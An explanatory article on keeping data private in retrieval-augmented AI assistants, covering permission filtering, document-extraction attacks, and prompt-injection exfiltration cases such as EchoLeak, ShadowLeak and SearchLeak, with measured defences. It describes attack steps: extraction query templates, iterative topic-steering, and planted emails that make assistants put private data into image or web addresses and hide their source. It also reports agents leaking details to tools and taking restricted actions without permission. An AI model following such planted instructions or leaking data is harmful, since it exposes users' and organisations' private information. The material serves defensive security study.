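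The wrong recipient can also be software. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents copied protected details into requests to software tools in 60 of 120 sessions. All the sessions used the same task, so the rate may not apply to other tasks. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) examines what an outsider could learn about internal documents from a research agent's web searches alone. For example, a search for the rules on dismissing 400 workers in Ohio could reveal a restructuring plan even if the agent's report never left the company.

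### Checking permissions before and after retrieval

The main remedies address different causes, and each leaves some risks in place:

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access reviews and narrower sharing links | Permissions are too wide | Nobody reviews a forgotten file |
| Permission checks before and after retrieval | A single control fails | The original permissions are wrong |
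| A separate store for each customer | A filter fails | Text leaks between one customer's own staff |
| Sensitivity labels | Permissions are too wide, or the assistant might tell the wrong person | A file has no label, or the software ignores it |
| Less context for the model | The assistant might tell the wrong person | Sensitive and essential text appear in the same passage |

A permission filter can run before or after retrieval. In the parental-leave example, all staff may open policy A and canteen menu C, but only the manager and HR may open note B. With k = 2, a filter that runs first leaves only A and C to retrieve, so the model receives both. If the filter runs afterwards, the retriever selects A and B, the filter removes B, and the model receives only A. If all the top results were private, the model would receive nothing, even if a permitted document ranked just below them.

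*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes filtering after retrieval as the easiest method to build but also the weakest, because the private text has already left the store and nothing else keeps it from the model if the filter fails. It calls this method insufficient on its own for regulated data. Its example system filters before retrieval and checks again afterwards.

Filtering before retrieval relies on access lists copied into the index, and these copies can become out of date. Every chunk has its own copy, so if the indexing software splits a report into 200 chunks, one change to the report's permissions requires 200 updates.

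A second check can catch stale permissions by checking the user's current access to each selected chunk in the original file store just before the model reads it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this kind of permission re-verification. With k = 5, the system needs at most five such checks per question, however large the index is. Someone who has just gained access will still not get the chunk, because the first filter excludes it, which is inconvenient but doesn't disclose anything.

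The software should also block a chunk if its permission record is missing, rather than leave that decision to the model. Zhao and Lin tested six models on 27 tasks and found that they took a restricted action in 3.5% of runs when the records showed that they lacked permission, and in 10.3% when the deciding record was missing. Four privacy tasks accounted for most of the gap. In one, agents had to check a running total of data sent abroad, and the rate rose from 11% to 72% when they couldn't see the full count.

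Some developers use a language model to decide who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) does this without requiring anyone to build a document classifier first, but it was right only 85% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, was 0.89. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) reports that a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. It also cites a filter for confidential business information that caught only about 74% of cases when questions didn't name the project. Employees often leave out a project's name, so a model's guess is a poor substitute for a permission list.

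### Separate stores and labels

A company that provides an assistant to several customers can give each customer a separate document store. A faulty permission filter then can't expose one customer's documents to another, as long as the system connects each user to the right store. Separate stores work well here because customers rarely share private files.

Separate stores are less practical inside a single company, where the same document may be meant for HR, managers and the legal team. Ten groups can form 1,023 audiences, and giving each its own store would require a lot of duplication and searching across many stores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore reserves separate stores for the most sensitive material and uses permission filters for the rest.

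Sensitivity labels can limit the damage from overly broad permissions. If the restructuring plan has a label that Copilot must exclude, Brenda won't get its contents through Copilot even though she has permission to open the file. A label can also stop the assistant from passing the plan's contents to someone else. But the label also blocks legitimate uses, such as an HR director asking Copilot to summarise the plan.

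### Giving the model less to disclose

An assistant can't repeat a passage it never received. *AirGapAgent*, a 2024 study cited by *Loyal Agents* (2026), limits an agent to the data its task requires. For the email about holiday cover, the assistant might receive the dates of the colleague's absence but not the reason.

An operator could also filter documents by the recipients' permissions. Before the assistant drafts an email to the team, the retriever would search only documents that the manager and every team member may open. This would exclude note B, but also facts that the manager is entitled to announce for the first time, so the manager would need a way to approve exceptions.

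Instructions are easier to add, but the evidence on them is mixed. In CI-Work, a prompt telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information lowered its violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but also lowered its conveyance from 93.0% to 81.0%. A prompt asking it to consider the sender, the recipient and each piece of information lowered violations to 22.1% and conveyance to 84.9%.

When Goel and Gurevych had agents name the recipient and the relevant norms before writing, leakage on attempted tasks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% across three models, while utility rose from 63.2% to 86.3%. They also tried having a separate model edit finished messages without seeing the task. This reduced overall leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, but utility fell from 63.3% to 22.5% because the editing model also removed essential information. The agent that writes the message can better judge what the recipient needs.

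It is hard to give a model less context when one passage contains both permitted and restricted facts. In *Contextual Candour*, Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) trained models to adjust the detail in an answer to the reader's role. For example, an analyst asking about quarterly performance would receive revenue trends, while an executive would also receive profit-margin targets and acquisition plans. On company and medical records, their models gave the appropriate level of detail in 53% to 90% of cases, compared with 7% to 51% for other methods.

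This approach requires information about the reader's role. The model also still reads the restricted facts, so any mistake can disclose them. The approach is most useful when a correct answer depends on those facts. When it doesn't, as with the reason for the colleague's leave, the operator should keep them out of the prompt.

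## How can a user extract documents a RAG system should keep private?

The employee in the parental-leave example received note B by accident, but a user can also seek private text deliberately. An extraction attack is a series of questions designed to make a RAG system reproduce its private documents. The attacker can ask questions and read the answers like any other user, but can't open the knowledge base, see the retriever's results or inspect the model.

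If the permission filters work, a user can extract only documents they could open anyway. Extraction mainly threatens systems that let users benefit from a collection but don't entitle them to a copy of it. For example, a medical chatbot may draw on other patients' consultations, and a publisher may sell answers from a database that it doesn't want customers to copy. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, argue that trade secrets don't belong in any RAG system. Useful answers have to disclose some of what the documents contain, so a defence can at best stop someone from rebuilding the collection.

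### Steering the search and asking for a copy

Most extraction queries have two parts, as Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Good and The Bad*, described:

query = information + command

The information part of the query steers the retriever towards certain documents, for instance by naming a disease. Without it, every query would be similar and return much the same documents. The command part instructs the model to repeat the text it received, since the model would normally answer in its own words.

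The command also affects the search, because the system turns the whole query into one embedding. Suppose two unrelated questions have the embeddings (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. If adding the same command to both changes the embeddings to (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the similarity rises to 0.5, and the two queries are more likely to retrieve the same documents. Zeng and colleagues found that a long command reduced the number of different documents retrieved, while a very short one often left unclear what the model should repeat.

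### The first studies

Zeng and colleagues built test systems on 500,000 emails from the energy company Enron and 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients. Each query retrieved two documents. They first sent 250 queries that used random web text as the information part. When the language model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, it copied at least 20 tokens word for word in response to 116 queries to the email system and 115 to the medical system.

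Queries aimed at particular diseases worked better. With the same model, 183 of 250 such queries led to copying, and they yielded 148 passages about the chosen diseases. Another 250 queries, aimed at contact details, extracted 205 pieces of personal information from the emails.

The study also found that RAG can help keep a model's training data private. Without retrieval, targeted prompts made a small open model reveal 245 email addresses from that data. With retrieved text in the prompt, it revealed at most four, probably because it relied on that text instead of what it had memorized.

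*Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten open models on 1,165 Wikipedia articles too new to be in their training data. It measured copying with ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. The models scored 46 to 99 out of 100. Training a model to follow instructions, which makes it more useful, also made it easier to exploit, raising its score by an average of 66 points.

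The researchers then attacked 25 customised GPTs, versions of ChatGPT to which their makers had added files. All 25 revealed text from those files, 17 after one query and the rest after two. In a longer test, 100 queries recovered about 42% of the first Harry Potter book from one GPT and 3% of the Wikipedia collection from another.

Those percentages are misleading without the size of each collection. The Wikipedia collection was about 20 times as long as the book, so the attacker recovered a smaller percentage of it but more text, roughly 50,000 words compared with 32,000 from the book.

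### Using each answer to choose the next question

Random queries often return the same documents. Zeng and colleagues' 250 untargeted queries to the medical system retrieved 500 results but only 331 different documents. In later attacks, the attacker uses the text already extracted to choose the next queries.

Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ALDEN*, do this by estimating which topics the knowledge base covers:

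1. A language model writes an ordinary-looking question and adds a command to reveal the retrieved text.
2. The software extracts keywords from the answer and groups similar ones into topics. A topic with more keywords gets a higher weight.
3. It gradually lowers the weight of topics that keep coming up, and picks a mix of topics that are far apart in meaning.
4. It drafts a question for each topic and sends the one with the highest score.

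The score rewards questions that cover likely topics and penalises overlap with earlier questions:

score = topic weight × (1 − greatest overlap with an earlier question)

Suppose one question has a topic weight of 0.4 but an overlap of 0.75, and another has a weight of 0.2 and an overlap of 0.25. The first scores 0.1 and the second 0.15, so the software asks about the less common topic.

In 250 queries to a system running Llama 2 7B, ALDEN extracted 574 different chunks from the medical conversations, compared with 445 for the best earlier attack. Across all the models and collections tested, 62% to 99.5% of its targeted queries revealed at least one personal detail, compared with 3.5% to 37.5% for the earlier attacks. Giving ALDEN the true spread of topics in the collection improved the results only slightly, so an operator gains little by keeping the subject matter secret.

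These counts are more useful for comparing attacks than as absolute numbers. The study's totals including duplicates reach 1,714 chunks, but 250 queries that retrieve three chunks each can return at most 750. Lyu and colleagues may have counted fragments of chunks separately.

Writing the attack's 250 queries with GPT-4o mini costs about two cents, according to Lyu and colleagues. At 20 to 26 seconds per query, the whole attack takes less than two hours.

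*SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026) generates queries from chunks it has already extracted, without needing a language model. It swaps some of a chunk's tokens so that the embedding moves away from the original and from other queries based on that chunk. It makes up to six variants of each chunk and sends the most different ones first, each with a request for a copy of the retrieved text. It then uses any new chunk to generate more queries.

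They tested the attack on five systems, each with 1,000 documents and a small open model. The first three systems received 2,000 queries and the other two 1,000. A document counted as recovered if the stolen text had a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the test with Llama Guard 3, a model that blocks unsafe questions and answers.

| Collection | Documents per query | Queries to recover half | Recovered by the end | Recovered with Llama Guard |
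|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 3 | 997 | 69.7% | 58.0% |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 942 | 68.5% | 50.7% |
| Neural Bridge (mixed topics) | 5 | 453 | 79.3% | 75.3% |
| TREC-COVID (medical research) | 10 | 219 | 92.1% | 91.8% |
| SciDocs (scientific papers) | 10 | 208 | 96.9% | 96.3% |

Llama Guard helped little because it is designed to detect harmful content, not attempts to extract documents. On the Wikipedia system it blocked 41% of the queries, but it classified about half of those as hate, probably because the retrieved articles covered wars and persecuted groups. On SciDocs it blocked only 1.2%.

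Coşğun and colleagues estimate that extracting half of a collection would cost 33 to 60 cents at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, or $33 to $60 at those of GPT-6 Astra. They applied these prices to token counts from the small models and did not attack GPT-6 itself. SNAPRAG makes few queries, but multiplying their number by the time per query gives 22 to 27 hours of local computing to extract half of a collection, with one graphics card for the attacker and another for the target.

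### What a limit on questions can do

An operator can limit how many questions each account may ask. If each answer exposes at most k documents, an attacker who wants a share s of N documents needs at least:

s × N / k questions

If each query returned five emails, extracting half of a 500,000-email collection would take at least 50,000 queries. An account limited to 100 queries a day would need 500 days. SNAPRAG extracted half of the SciDocs collection with 208 queries, which would take three days under the same limit.

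A rate limit can protect a large collection from wholesale copying, although an attacker can open more accounts. It does much less for a small collection, and almost nothing for a single document such as note B. Retrieving fewer documents per question also slows the attacker, but ordinary users may then miss relevant text.

### Questions that never ask for a copy

An attacker can leave out the command and ask many normal questions. IKEA, a 2025 attack, starts with a list of topics that the knowledge base probably covers. It drops topics that produce refusals or empty answers and sends more questions about topics similar to those that get answers. RAGCrawler builds a graph of the facts it has collected and sends questions about the areas where the graph has few facts.

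These attacks collect information without reproducing the documents' wording. Suppose note B contained this 11-word sentence: "Sara will take leave from May because her baby is ill." The assistant might tell the attacker, also in 11 words: "The newborn is unwell, so Sara starts her leave in May." The longest sequence they share in the same order is "Sara … leave … May". ROUGE-L compares its length with the lengths of both texts:

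ROUGE-L = 2 × 3 / (11 + 11) ≈ 0.27

The answer reveals everything sensitive in the sentence, but it scores well below the 0.5 that SNAPRAG's test required. A filter for long copied strings would also miss it.

Coşğun and colleagues measured this gap by sending 1,000 RAGCrawler queries to each of their five systems. By the copying measure, RAGCrawler recovered at most 1% of the documents, but the queries that produced useful answers retrieved 38% to 84% of the collection. The second measure overstates the theft because it counts a retrieved document even if the answer used only one fact from it, or none. Neither measure counts how many private facts the attacker learned.

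### Six attacks on common ground

Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, presented at KDD, a data-mining conference. They tested the attacks on the medical conversations, the Enron emails, passages from Harry Potter and an encyclopedia of Pokémon. They used three embedding models of different sizes, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as answering models. Every attack except IKEA used the same command, so the differences in results come mainly from how each attack steered retrieval.

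One of their measures is the number of different documents retrieved divided by the total number of results. If ten queries return three documents each, and those 30 results include 12 different documents, the score is 40%. The table shows averages over the four collections, with and without a filter that discards documents too dissimilar to the query.

| Attack | How it steers retrieval | No defence | Similarity threshold |
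|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | Strings of random tokens | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | Token strings aimed at points typical of normal text | 56.9% | 28.7% |
| DGEA | Token strings aimed far from the text already extracted | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | New topics, alternating with continuations of stolen passages | 26.5% | 22.4% |
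| IKEA | Ordinary questions about topics that worked before | 24.5% | 31.3% |

DGEA explored the most widely, but it worked well only when the attacker used the same embedding model as the target. CopyBreak and IKEA use natural-language queries, so they worked about equally well whichever embedding model the target used. Making each new query differ from the earlier ones raised the random-embedding attack's score from 56.9% to 71.8% without a defence, and IKEA's from 24.5% to 35.5%.

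The format of the knowledge base also mattered. Storing documents as short linked facts, such as a patient's name connected to a diagnosis, exposed more private information per token than storing whole documents. Fixed-length chunks exposed the least because they cut up the text and repeated parts of it.

### What four defences stop

**A similarity threshold** works against queries that don't resemble real questions. DGEA's queries mostly had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 to the documents they retrieved, while those of CopyBreak and IKEA centred on 0.4. A threshold of 0.3 therefore removes much of what DGEA retrieves but leaves the other two attacks largely intact. IKEA's reported score rose, probably because the filter removed repeated documents from the total.

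A similarity threshold of 0.5 or 0.7 stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also made the system miss more of the documents that honest users needed. In Xian and colleagues' medical study, the best clean documents had an average cosine similarity to the question of only about 0.34, so a threshold of 0.5 would discard many of them. An operator has to choose the threshold for each retriever by testing it on real questions.

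**A system instruction** tells the model not to reveal private or raw text from the documents. In the benchmark, it reduced copying by attacks that used a command but did little against IKEA. In an earlier study, Qi, Zhang and colleagues found a much weaker effect. Telling Llama 3 8B not to repeat anything from its context lowered the share of text recovered only from 88.9% to 87.6%. Changing how the model processes the order of its input lowered it to 58.0%, and combining the two, to 52.3%. The two studies used different documents, attacks and measures, so their results are not directly comparable.

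**Summarising** has the model condense the retrieved text to what the question needs. In the benchmark's tests on two further medical collections, this cut DGEA's word-for-word overlap from 53% to 21% on the Chinese collection and from 99% to 13% on the Vietnamese one. IKEA's overlap was at most 2% even without summarising.

Summarising changes the wording but may keep the facts the attacker wants. Zeng and colleagues found that it halved the success of untargeted attacks, but that attackers extracted more personal information from the Enron emails. It also had little effect on ALDEN. Summarising affects honest users too, since an employee who needs the exact wording of the leave policy would get a summary instead.

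**Query screening** uses a language model to reject questions that seem intended to extract documents. It blocked most attack queries before they reached the retriever, but not IKEA's, which contain nothing suspicious. Qi, Sahu and colleagues don't report how often it blocked legitimate questions, such as a request to quote the clause on notice periods word for word, which could easily look like an attack.

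The researchers also tested SAGE, which replaces every document with a reworded version before indexing. On the two smaller collections, it reduced the similarity in meaning between answers and documents more than summarising or a system instruction did. But rewording the Enron emails would cost about $6,100 and take more than ten days, and the operator would also have to reword each new or updated document.

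### Markers in the retrieved text

CanaryRAG, a defence by Xie and colleagues, inserts unique markers called canaries into the retrieved chunks. The markers serve no purpose in an answer, so if one appears while the model is writing its reply, the system stops. An attacker could tell the model to omit the markers or encode its output, so CanaryRAG also runs each question a second time in the background with an instruction to print the markers. If they don't appear in that second run, the question probably contains an instruction to hide them.

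The researchers tested two adaptive attacks on three systems with 500 chunks each, allowing up to 1,500 queries per attack. Without a defence, the attacks recovered 50% to 97% of the chunks. CanaryRAG reduced this to 0.2% to 8.8%, even though the researchers let the attacker continue after detection. In the same tests, summarising cut recovery by about a third on average, and re-ranking the documents by relevance barely changed it.

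When the attacker tried to hide the markers, the first run alone detected 23% to 52% of attempts, and both runs together detected 94% to 96%. The defence wrongly interrupted at most 0.15% of answers to ordinary questions. With the second run, it uses 1.9 times the computation of an unprotected system.

CanaryRAG doesn't address attacks such as IKEA, which use normal questions. A normal question doesn't lead the model to print the markers in the first run or hide them in the second, so both runs look fine. Comparing the meaning of the answer with the documents doesn't solve the problem either, because a good answer should be close in meaning to its sources whether the user wants one fact or is collecting thousands.

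Xie and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope because they are a slow and inaccurate way to rebuild a collection. That is reasonable for a publisher worried about losing a database, but less reassuring for a patient, because disclosing even one fact can harm them.

### Finding out whether a document is there

An attacker who already knows part of a document can use membership inference to check whether the knowledge base contains it. One method is to ask about a detail that probably appears nowhere else. A correct answer suggests that the document is there, unless the model learned the detail in training.

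The presence of a document can itself be sensitive, and not only in a hospital. A company's name in a law firm's merger files could reveal a planned takeover. Copilot's reply about Project Bunny revealed that a document existed. Extraction queries can also be legitimate. Qi, Zhang and colleagues suggest that copyright owners could use them to check whether a system contains their books.

Differential privacy can limit what an attacker learns from an answer. It adds randomness so that removing any one document changes the probability of each possible answer by only a limited factor:

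P(answer with the document) ≤ e^ε × P(answer without it)

The same limit applies in the other direction. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. If an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a patient's file is in the collection, one answer with ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most about 1.1%. But the privacy loss adds up over repeated questions. After 100 answers, simple addition gives ε = 10, which allows the odds to grow by a factor of about 22,000. More careful accounting gives a lower ε, but the operator still has to stop answering at some point or accept weaker privacy.

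Differential privacy is especially hard to apply to RAG because many answers depend on a single document. If policy A is the only source for the notice period, removing it should change the answer completely, which is what differential privacy prevents. The method suits questions that many documents answer together, such as which side effects patients commonly report. For these, a system can have the model answer from separate groups of patient files, count the answers and add random noise to the counts before choosing one.

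### Stolen embeddings and agents' memories

An attacker who steals a vector database may be able to recover text from the embeddings alone. One method uses a model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings to guess the text behind a stolen embedding, then revises the guess until its embedding nearly matches the stolen one. Operators should therefore protect embeddings as carefully as the documents they represent, and delete both together. Adding noise to the embeddings can make recovery harder but also makes searches less accurate. When Lyu and colleagues added noise to document embeddings as a defence against ALDEN, large amounts made the system less useful.

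AI agents also store private data when they save information about users for later conversations. Many providers give each user a separate memory, so one user's questions can't retrieve another's records. In *Isolated but Exposed*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) got around this separation with a malicious tool, an outside service that the agent uses on the victim's behalf.

An agent may include saved information in its request to a tool. A service that books medical appointments, for example, might receive details of the user's health. The replies from Gao and colleagues' tool made the agent retrieve and send more records, and left instructions in the agent's memory to continue later. With agents based on GPT-5 mini, the attack extracted 80% of the records with no limit on how many times users triggered the tool, and 47% when they triggered it 20 times. The attacker didn't have to ask the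 agent for another user's data, because the victim's own agent sent it.

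## How can a planted message make an assistant send private data out?

An extraction attack requires an attacker who can question the system. Outsiders usually can't question a company's internal assistant, but they can email the company's employees. If the assistant retrieves such an email and follows instructions in it, it can collect private data and send it somewhere the outsider can read it. Security researchers call this transfer exfiltration, and in this case a loss of integrity leads to a loss of confidentiality.

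### Three conditions for a leak

According to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), a planted message can make an assistant send out private data if the assistant can access that data, reads content that an attacker may have written, and can communicate with the outside world.

Developers can easily meet the last condition by accident, because a web address can carry information as well as a destination. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the full addresses visitors request. Suppose the manager in the parental-leave example asks the assistant who will be away in May. The retriever returns note B and an outsider's email containing instructions. The model follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer, with the reason for the colleague's leave in the image's address. When the manager's browser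 tries to load the image, the reason appears in the outsider's log, though the manager may see only a broken image.

Removing any one condition stops the leak. If the assistant never reads outside email, the attacker's instruction doesn't reach the model. If the assistant can't access note B, the model may follow the instruction but has nothing private to send. If the software never contacts outside addresses, the private details may end up in the answer, but only the manager sees them.

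An assistant that cannot send data out can still repeat a planted falsehood or follow an email's instructions to give a bad answer. Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed data-theft flaws by blocking the channel used to send the data, which stops the theft but leaves the model as easy to mislead as before.

Leaks through image loading were common before 2025. Rehberger's *Trust No AI* (2024) lists 11 products in which he found one, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Bing Chat in May 2023 by restricting where the browser could load images from, according to *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. He also describes a 2024 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a phishing email make Copilot search the user's inbox and put what it found into a link. The user still had to click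 the link for the data to leak.

### EchoLeak, step by step

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that didn't need the click. They called it EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, gives the team's own account. The attack crossed four boundaries:

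| Boundary | What happened | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| From outside to inside | Copilot retrieved an outsider's email along with internal material | A classifier for prompt injections didn't flag the email |
| From data to instruction | The model treated the email's text as a request to carry out | Nothing in the prompt reliably separated the email from the user's question |
| From private context to answer | The model put sensitive details into a web address in its answer | A filter for outside links didn't remove the address |
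| From answer to outside | The user's browser loaded the address as an image | The browser allowed only approved domains, but a Microsoft service on the list passed the request on |

The attacker first had to get the email retrieved, just as the planted text in PoisonedRAG has to reach the top-k results. Aim's researchers wrote a long email covering several workplace topics, including leave of absence, so that different chunks could match different questions.

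Ravia explains that the classifier had a hard task because developers have few real attacks to train on, and an instruction meant for a model can look like an ordinary request addressed to the email's recipient. Willison is sceptical of such filters and calls a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security. If each email had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one through.

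Copilot's permission checks didn't help, because Copilot was working for a user who could open everything it revealed. Aim uses the term "LLM scope violation" for cases like this, where text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any files or messages that Copilot had retrieved. Oversharing increases the possible damage because it lets Copilot retrieve more for each user.

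The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer didn't cite it. The saleswoman in the ConfusedPilot test used a similar request to hide her false report.

In EchoLeak, which Aim describes as a "zero-click" attack, the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email or click anything in it, but did have to use Copilot. Reddy and Gujral's (2025) case study of the flaw, *EchoLeak*, assumes that the victim occasionally asks Copilot for something, such as a summary of recent emails.

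### Five months to a fix, and two scores

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft soon after finding it. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman (*New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, 2025) that Microsoft tried a fix in April 2025 but found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix, which Microsoft made on its own servers, to May. Microsoft and Aim made the flaw public on 11 June. Gruss called five months very long for such a repair and said that the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new kind of flaw.

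Microsoft told Goldman that the flaw had not affected any customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that lists exploitation as "none". Customers could not easily have checked this, because a successful attack would have shown them little more than a broken image.

The same entry contains two severity scores on a ten-point scale. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3, which counts as critical, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, which counts as high. Both agree that an attacker could use it over a network, without an account or any action by the victim, and that the loss of confidentiality was high. Each score combines a rating for how easy the flaw is to exploit with a rating for its impact:

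US database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

Microsoft judged that the flaw's effects reached beyond the vulnerable component, which adds the factor of 1.08 and raises the impact rating. It also counted a small loss of integrity, presumably because the email altered Copilot's behaviour. The US database counted neither. Counting only the wider reach would raise its score to 8.6, and counting only the integrity loss would raise it to 8.2. Both organisations rated the attack as equally easy to carry out, so the gap comes from their different views of what it damaged.

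Aim's accounts differ on whether customers could have protected themselves. Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's question-and-answer page, *EchoLeak*, mentions that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside emails. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's patches reportedly added such options, so the setting may not have existed when Aim found the flaw.

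### ShadowLeak and SearchLeak

Aim's attack needed the victim's browser to load an image. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes a later attack that didn't involve the browser. Radware's researchers targeted Deep Research, ChatGPT's research agent, when a user had connected it to Gmail. When the user asked for a report based on the day's emails, the agent read an email from the attacker and an HR message containing an employee's name and address. It then opened an external URL that contained those details.

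The agent made this request from OpenAI's servers. A company's web filters and browser rules could not block it because the data did not leave through the company's network. The user saw no sign of the leak. ChatGPT already restricted the addresses from which it would display images, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages the agent could open.

Radware's first attempts failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious. After several revisions, the researchers reached a 100% success rate in repeated tests, though they don't give the number of runs. They reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and acknowledged it on 3 September.

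Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a second attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, this time on its company-wide search. The victim had to click a link, which led to a genuine Microsoft site and so gave ordinary phishing filters little to catch. The link opened the search page with a query already filled in, and Copilot treated that query as instructions. The attack then depended on two more weaknesses:

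- The browser loaded images while Copilot was still writing, before a safeguard that would have turned them into harmless text took effect.
- A Microsoft service on the list of approved image domains fetched the attacker's address, as in EchoLeak.

Varonis, a data-security company, points out that the attack needed all three weaknesses. Its demonstration extracted only an email's subject line, but a subject line can contain a one-time login code.

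| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | ChatGPT's Deep Research | Microsoft 365 Copilot's company search |
| Where the instruction came from | An outside email | An outside email | A link |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot a question | Asked for a report on emails | Clicked once |
| How the data left | The browser, then a Microsoft service | OpenAI's servers | The browser, then a Microsoft service |
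| When the vendor fixed it | May 2025 | August 2025 | By 4 June 2026 |

Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), labels the flaw critical but scores it only 6.5 and lists it as not exploited. Unlike with EchoLeak, Microsoft rated the flaw as requiring action by the victim, with no effects beyond the vulnerable component and no loss of integrity. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that the US database scored it higher than Microsoft this time, at 7.5. Microsoft's ratings would also give 7.5 if the attack needed no click, so Microsoft and the database may have treated the click differently.

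### Keeping outside text away from private data

The most direct defence is to keep the attacker's text and the private data out of the same prompt. Reddy and Gujral call for a hard separation, but their example puts markers around outside text and tells the model not to follow commands inside them. This works only if the model respects the markers, and Ye and colleagues' tests of role tags showed that it may not.

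A stricter system would never give the model outside emails and private files at the same time. It could summarise a supplier's email in one session and search the company's contracts in another, but it couldn't tell an employee whether the supplier's new price matches the contract. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that keeping outside messages away from Copilot makes it less useful, but they don't measure by how much.

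An operator could recover some of that usefulness by letting the first session pass a single value in a fixed format, such as a price or a date, to the second. A free-text summary would be riskier because it could carry the attacker's instruction with it. The value could still be false, so this method protects the privacy of the contracts better than the accuracy of the answer.

### Tracking where each piece of context came from

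Another approach allows both kinds of text into the prompt but restricts what the assistant can do afterwards. Reddy and Gujral recommend access control based on provenance. In a simple version, software labels each chunk by its origin and sensitivity, and then applies a rule that the model can't change:

outside text in context + private data in context → no automatic outgoing requests

The software lets the assistant load an image from the web if the manager's question retrieves only policy A and note B, but blocks the image if the question also retrieves the outsider's email. This rule doesn't depend on recognising the email as malicious, so it could have stopped EchoLeak after the classifier failed. But the block would have had to cover Microsoft's own services too, since one of them relayed the data.

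The labels must also be accurate. A colleague may forward an outsider's email, or a support system may turn one into an internal ticket, so that the text seems to come from inside the organization. To stop SearchLeak, the software would have had to treat the query as outside text even though it appeared in the user's own search box. The labels must also carry over into summaries and saved memories, as with other provenance records.

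This rule could often interrupt work, because most people's mailboxes are full of outside email and many ordinary questions would bring outside text and private data together. Asking the user to approve each outgoing request would keep more functions available, but the user would see frequent prompts.

### Restricting links, images and requests

Limits on outgoing traffic work even if the model has already followed the attacker's instruction. The usual limit is a list of approved domains, but both Copilot attacks got past such a list by using an approved service that fetched other addresses on request. Varonis advises operators to check their lists for such services and to make answers safe before the browser displays any part of them. OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and that a strict list leads to frequent false alarms.

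OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the domain. Its crawler, which has no access to users' conversations or accounts, builds an index of public web pages. The agent can automatically open any address in this index. An address containing the reason for a colleague's leave would almost certainly not be there, because nobody has published it. If an address is not in the index, the agent tries another site or warns the user. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes the same protection for searches and page visits by Deep Research, the agent that ShadowLeak exploited.

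Harmless addresses also fail the check if the crawler hasn't seen them, such as a new page or a private link to a shared file. The check doesn't assess whether a page is truthful or contains planted instructions, and Rehberger argues in his blog post that small amounts of information can still leak. An earlier ChatGPT restriction allowed the agent to open addresses only exactly as it received them, but Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a full bypass, which Radware (2026) announced in January.

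Users who need stricter limits can turn on Lockdown Mode. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). In this mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so its search results may be out of date or missing. It can't download files and may not show images in ordinary answers. Deep Research and agent mode are unavailable. OpenAI considers Lockdown Mode unnecessary for most users and recommends it mainly to people who handle sensitive data.

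OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* warns that a hidden instruction in an uploaded file could still cause a wrong answer with the setting on. Connected apps can also let data out, and Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn them all off in company workspaces. An assistant that can't open a web page could still leak note B by copying it into a shared document that an outsider can read. OpenAI advises administrators not to let the assistant write to an app unless they are sure that an attacker can't see the result.

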